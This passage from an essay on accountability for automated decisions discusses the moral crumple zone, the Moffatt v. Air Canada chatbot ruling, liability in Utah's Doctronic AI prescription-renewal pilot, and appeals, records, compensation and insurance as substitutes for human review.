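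The argument is weaker for a narrow, proven task than for a vague, open-ended one. The people who authorised the permit program didn't know whom it would wrongly refuse, but their tests told them roughly how often it would err. They accepted that error rate and can fairly be asked to defend it. If they ignored a warning about the lag in the register, they are to blame for the refusals that followed. If they took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame for the remaining errors, just as nobody may be to blame when a well-tested drug causes a rare reaction. That seems tolerable, provided someone still compensates the applicant and explains the error. It would be much worse if the city concluded that it owed the applicant nothing because nobody was to blame.

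### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can appear to close the gap by keeping someone to sign the decisions. That person may become a "moral crumple zone", a term from a 2019 paper by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a person in a highly automated system may bear the brunt of the moral and legal responsibility when the system as a whole malfunctions. Elish notes that this can happen by accident or by design.

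The permit officer with six hundred files to clear by five o'clock is in this position. If the program wrongly refuses a nurse, the letter carries the officer's name, but not those of the manager who set the pace or the official who chose the address rule. Blaming the officer also leaves the cause in place, because even if the city retrains or replaces her, whoever holds the job will sign the same refusals.

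Removing her from the process can therefore be fairer than keeping her. She no longer takes the blame for decisions she couldn't control, and the city can't point to her signature when asked who decided. Applicants may gain too, because where the law gives people a right to human intervention only in automated decisions, a signature lets the city argue that a human has already been involved.

This holds only if someone else becomes responsible when she leaves. Holding her responsible was unfair, but if the city removes her and names nobody, no one answers for the decisions. It also holds only if she couldn't do the job. An officer who could properly review sixty files a day should get sixty, at least where her review would prevent serious harm. Even a token reviewer occasionally notices a problem, as the one conscientious person did for Catherine Taylor, so the city has to provide another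 way for such a case to reach a human.

### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada once tried to treat its chatbot as responsible for itself. A customer, Mr Moffatt, relied on fare information from the chatbot when he booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The airline later refused his application for a partial refund. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the airline's bereavement travel page.

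Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It replied that the chatbot was still just a part of the airline's website (Low, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024).

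The case shows how an organisation can be liable for an AI system it deploys without any employee first being found at fault. Nobody at Air Canada had approved the chatbot's answer, and Moffatt didn't have to identify someone who should have. He had to establish negligent misrepresentation. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, this required showing that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that he relied on it and lost money as a result.

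A small-claims tribunal decided the case, so courts don't have to follow it. It also concerned wrong information from a chatbot, whereas staff refused the refund. The harder problem for victims is that liability depended on negligence. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. A company that had tested its system on 30,000 cases and monitored it every month could argue that it had. The evidence that justified removing the reviewer would then also be the company's defence against anyone the system harmed. Under a negligence rule, the better the system, the more likely the victims of its remaining errors are to bear their own losses.

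Contract law doesn't usually require proof of carelessness, but a customer may still be unable to enforce what a company's software promised. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a Reddit post from February 2026 about an AI chat assistant that invented an 80% discount, after which a customer ordered goods worth more than £8,000. The article argues that a business should honour what a chatbot says on its behalf. That is a good rule for a small discount, but the case for applying it to an 80% discount is less clear, because a customer who should have realised the discount was a mistake has a weaker claim, as under the UNCITRAL model law.

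When a system combines products from several companies, the victim shouldn't have to work out which one failed. Under Artzt and deVadoss's proposal, choosing to let an agent act without review would create legal duties, and the parties would explicitly divide responsibility beforehand. For the permit program, the simplest arrangement is for the applicant to claim against the city, which can then recover the money from its software supplier if the supplier was at fault.

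### The doctor named on the prescription

Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board but was speaking for himself, has asked who is liable for problems caused by a refill, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026).

The state's agreement with Doctronic doesn't resolve the issue he raised, because it doesn't change the law on who must compensate an injured patient. The licensing division gave up some of its own enforcement, but patients, other members of the public and the rest of the state government kept every legal remedy. Doctronic also agreed to protect the division and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy from the cost of any claims arising from its work under the agreement. The patient with the ulcer can therefore still sue, though it's unclear whom she should sue.

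Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello told Marketplace that it is unclear whether the company behind the AI will have the same responsibility, and that the courts haven't settled this mostly because nobody has asked them to. The type of claim a patient could bring is also uncertain. Doctronic's executives see the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but some experts think it belongs under federal rules for medical technology. If a court treated the renewal as medical care, the patient would probably have to show that it fell below a professional standard, whereas a claim that treated the AI as a product would require her to show a defect.

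Doctronic's *Terms of Service* suggest that the doctor answers for a prescription renewal no human reviewed. Each renewal is issued under a named doctor from an affiliated medical group, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal", and counts as that doctor's practice of medicine. The AI may authorise the renewal under that doctor's protocol.

Whether this makes her a moral crumple zone depends on the protocol. If she wrote it or studied it before approving it, sees the results and can stop the renewals, she has enough control over the system to answer for it. If the company wrote it and only uses her licence, she has less control than the permit officer, who could at least open a file. The licensing division's promise not to discipline a doctor merely for being named doesn't stop a patient from suing her. The licensing standards for these doctors still exist, but the division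 has promised not to enforce some of them, which fits poorly with the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, where the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the standards as "untouched".

Doctronic's position has changed since the pilot began. In March 2026, Mello criticised terms of service that disclaimed liability for harm, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state later listed clearer liability terms among its improvements to the pilot, and it now prohibits participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Doctronic's current terms exempt Utah renewals from the disclaimers for its general chatbot and from the general limit on damages, which is $200 or six months' payments, whichever is greater.

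Unless they opt out within 30 days, patients must still take most disputes to private arbitration, although small claims can go to court. They also can't join a class action, so if one software fault injures forty people, each has to bring a separate claim and prove the same fault. If most of those claims go to arbitrators, it may be a long time before a court hears the case that would settle Mello's question.

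### A responsible person, records and notice

An organisation that stops reviewing each decision needs another way to provide the accountability and oversight expected of a reviewer. *When AI Runs Itself* (2026), an article by the law firm Katten, suggests appointing a senior person to answer for a highly autonomous system. It takes the idea from financial regulation, which requires firms such as broker-dealers to name the people who supervise their automated systems. The senior person would need the authority to pause or restrict the system and enough understanding of it to know when.

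Making a manager responsible for an agent's decisions mainly keeps power with someone who can be held accountable. It can also preserve some of the freedom not to use that power. For example, a lender's manager could decide that the agent will never sue over less than €200 or while a borrower is in hospital. But she sets policy and doesn't know the borrowers, so she can't notice when one of them deserves an exception for a reason nobody foresaw. If she is responsible for fifty systems and has time to understand three, the organisation has only shifted the blame to a more senior person who still has little control over most of them.

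Records and reasons help people understand a decision and find its errors. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic promised to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review. The patient could use them to show that she had mentioned the ulcer. But the same agreement excuses the AI from the usual telehealth duty to make medical records available to patients, so the patient, who has the best reason to check the log, may not be able to see it. A log doesn't guarantee a true explanation, but it should at least contain the facts the system used, the rule it applied and the software version, all of which someone else can check.

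Telling people that no human decided their case supports their right to a hearing, because they can't ask for a person if they think one has already considered it. Before a patient starts a prescription renewal, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain, and she must acknowledge this before continuing. That is better than a line in the terms of service, but it comes before there is a decision to question. Her prescription then arrives with a doctor's name on it, and she could reasonably assume that the doctor read her answers. A short statement on the prescription that no doctor reviewed it, with a number to call, would be more useful. Even so, a notice protects only people who read it and have somewhere to challenge the decision.

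### Appeals

A quick appeal to a human who can change the result is the most effective substitute for human review before the decision. It gives the applicant a hearing, lets someone consider unusual circumstances and can correct an error. It also directs reviewers to the cases where they are most useful, because people who were wrongly refused have more reason to appeal.

Suppose the permit program refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly refused and 5% of the others appeal, the office receives ten appeals, six of them justified. That 60% error rate is far above the rate at which review starts to do more good than harm. An officer who catches half of the errors and overturns 2% of correct decisions will correct three wrongful refusals and almost never grant a permit by mistake.

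But 17 of the 20 wrongful refusals still stand. Three people appealed and lost, and 14 never appealed, perhaps because they didn't know the refusal was wrong or couldn't spare the time. An office that judged its program by successful appeals would count three errors instead of 20. The success rate of appeals, here 30%, doesn't measure the true error rate either, because people who appeal aren't a random sample. Robodebt lasted for years even though its victims could dispute their debts.

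Software has one advantage here because its errors repeat, so a program that wrongly refused one new resident has probably refused others for the same reason. After each successful appeal, the office should search its records for everyone affected by the same fault and correct those decisions without waiting for them to ask. Appeals would then also help many of the people who did not file one.

The appeal must also be heard before the decision takes effect, by someone who can look at the case afresh. If a fine takes effect before the hearing, the resident may have to pay it and wait for a refund. The officer who hears the appeal should form her own view from the file before reading the program's reasons.

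Appeals help much less when the error is granting a request. The patient with the ulcer asked for her tablets and got them, so she had nothing to appeal. Doctronic's terms let her request a doctor's review at any point in the renewal process, but she would have to suspect a problem that the AI had missed. The organisation has to look for harmful approvals itself, by checking samples and contacting patients after a renewal.

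### Compensation and insurance

Compensation without proof of fault addresses the weakness of negligence law. The patient would have to show only that the AI should not have renewed the drug and that the renewal injured her, not that Doctronic had been careless. The people who benefit from automation would pay for its remaining errors, and the company would have a financial reason to make fewer of them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, applies a similar rule to makers of defective software. It covers injuries and property damage but would not compensate someone who was only refused a parking permit.

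A city could set up its own scheme and pay €100 for every wrongful refusal. In the example, it would pay only €300 in total, because three of the 20 people wrongly refused by its program appealed. Its financial incentive to improve the program would be only 15% as strong as if all 20 claimed. Searching for similar cases after an appeal would increase what the city pays, which is a reason to make the search compulsory. Compensation also doesn't provide a hearing or reasons, and an organisation may find it cheaper to keep paying than to fix the fault. Nor does compensation justify accepting a higher risk of errors that can kill.

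Insurance makes it more likely that there will be money to compensate people who are harmed. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy covering its AI, which the company says holds the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor. But a policy pays only for liability that the law imposes, and courts have not yet decided what standard applies. Insurers may still help prevent errors by requiring tests before they offer cover or by charging more for riskier drugs. At first, they will have few past claims on which to base their prices.

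Doctronic's terms cap the company's total liability for renewals at the limits of the relevant insurance, unless the law forbids such a cap. Suppose a policy pays at most $3 million a year, and one faulty update injures 40 patients who each lose $200,000. Their losses total $8 million, so if they have to share the policy, they will recover at most 37.5% of what they lost.

Utah now requires companies in its pilots to carry insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. Self-insurance is the weaker choice for a young company because a fault serious enough to injure many patients could also leave it unable to pay them. The state could instead require outside insurance with a minimum amount of cover for each patient, including for injuries discovered after the pilot ends.
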